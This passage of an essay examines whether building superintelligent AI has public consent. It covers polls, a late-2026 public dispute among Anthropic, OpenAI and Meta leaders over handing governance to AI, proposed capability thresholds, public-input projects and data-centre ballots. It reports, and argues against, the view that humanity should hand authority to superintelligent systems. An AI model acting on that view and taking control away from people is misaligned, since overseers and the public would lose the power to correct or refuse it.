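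If the risks are real, superintelligent AI is less like a book than like a chemical plant that might poison the surrounding town. The plant's owners need a permit, and they can't answer complaints by saying that nobody is forced to buy their chemicals. If superintelligent AI could kill people who never agreed to it, or would give a company or an AI system power over everyone else, the public has a claim to decide whether anyone may build it.

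That claim has to go through institutions. A poll has no legal force, and an elected government may have good reasons to disagree with it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that, around the time of the 2025 statement, senior White House officials were dismissing existential risk and accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Those officials served a president elected a year earlier, but few people had voted on the basis of AI policy, so the election is weak evidence that the public supported building superintelligent AI.

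Without a law, it seems too strong to say that majority opposition makes the work illegitimate, but it does mean that companies can't claim to have the public's consent. The opposition also gives legislators a strong reason to put the question to a proper decision, and makes it worse if companies lobby to prevent one.

A majority's decision against building is also easier to reverse than a decision in favour, because a public that says yes and loses control may never get to decide again. If saying no turns out to be wrong, the public can say yes ten years later, though that would not undo any harm the delay caused in the meantime.

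OpenAI's standards imply that the public should have a say. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an earlier proposal by three of the company's leaders that the limits and goals of superintelligent systems should be set democratically. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI labs. Whether to build superintelligence is arguably the most important of these decisions, yet OpenAI has been working towards it without a democratic decision to do so.

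### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether humans should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had already addressed the subject in an October lecture. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry largely accepts that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said it accepts this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website with a note that the views were his own.

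*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation that fits Ball's account. An unnamed researcher at a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He most feared that everyone might die. Teslo had already found such views to be common, though she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks.

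If a handover of power to AI is inevitable, as some people claim, public consent to it would mean very little, because consent requires a chance to refuse. But some of the people who make this claim are building the technology, and their decisions affect whether a handover happens.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue largely that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare it with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

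Rival executives had already spoken against the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

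Mills collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI systems in a future economy might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

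Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views.

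Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

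The named executives agree that AI should not govern. Amodei's reason is also procedural. He compared AI rule with autocracy and said that faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. This directly answers the argument about results that Mills attributed to some of his employees.

The line between performing a task and governing is unclear. Driving a car is plainly a task, but distributing a society's resources is much of what governments do. AI systems that did it with binding authority would be ruling, even if their criteria came from human values. Amodei described this as only one possibility, and under Sætra's conditions people could set the criteria and keep the power to change them. Altman and Wang have the same problem, since their companies also sell systems that do more and more work without human direction. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears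 a world in which people no longer understand finance or politics. That could happen even if AI systems only performed tasks.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI companies agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce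 it or how society would decide.

### How the public can take part now

AI companies have run several projects to collect the public's views. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each that year to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. These projects gave ordinary people some influence over a real product, or tested ways to do so. But they mostly dealt with how a model should behave, for instance when a user wants medical advice, and assumed that the company would build it. The companies also chose the questions and could ignore the answers.

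The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues cover broader questions, and Agnew hopes to turn the answers into technical standards for testing AI models. Those standards could improve models' accuracy about people in places such as Kenya or Indonesia, but they wouldn't give those people any power over what companies build. If a model can predict their objections accurately, it may also be tempting to stop asking them.

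Local votes on data centres have more force than public-input exercises, because a restriction that voters pass can stop a data centre from being built. No public-input exercise has done that. On 3 November 2026, Americans sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, Political Wire reported. CNBC had counted 41 such measures in 10 states. The result fits a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year, cited by Castro, in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 14% were comfortable with one nearby.

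However, these votes were about data centres, not superintelligent AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. Someone who voted no for that reason might be happy for the company to build the same centre in the next state, which it can usually do. If enough towns refused, computing power would become more expensive and AI development might slow down, but without anyone having decided how capable AI should become.

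Most Americans feel they have little or no say over AI. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults in May about how much say they felt they had in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. Almost half (48.7%) felt they had none and 29.7% felt they had little, a total of 78.4%. Another 14.4% felt they had some, and only 7.1% felt they had a lot.

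Many Americans might give the same answers about defence or banking, and Verasight didn't report a comparison, so this result doesn't show that AI is a special case. The question also combined companies with government, although people elect only the government. Asking about companies and government separately, and also about another industry, would show whether people feel shut out of AI in particular or of politics in general.

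In the same survey, 62.7% agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations rather than ordinary Americans. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. People who feel they have no say in a decision might still accept it if they expected to gain from it, but many of these respondents apparently don't expect to.
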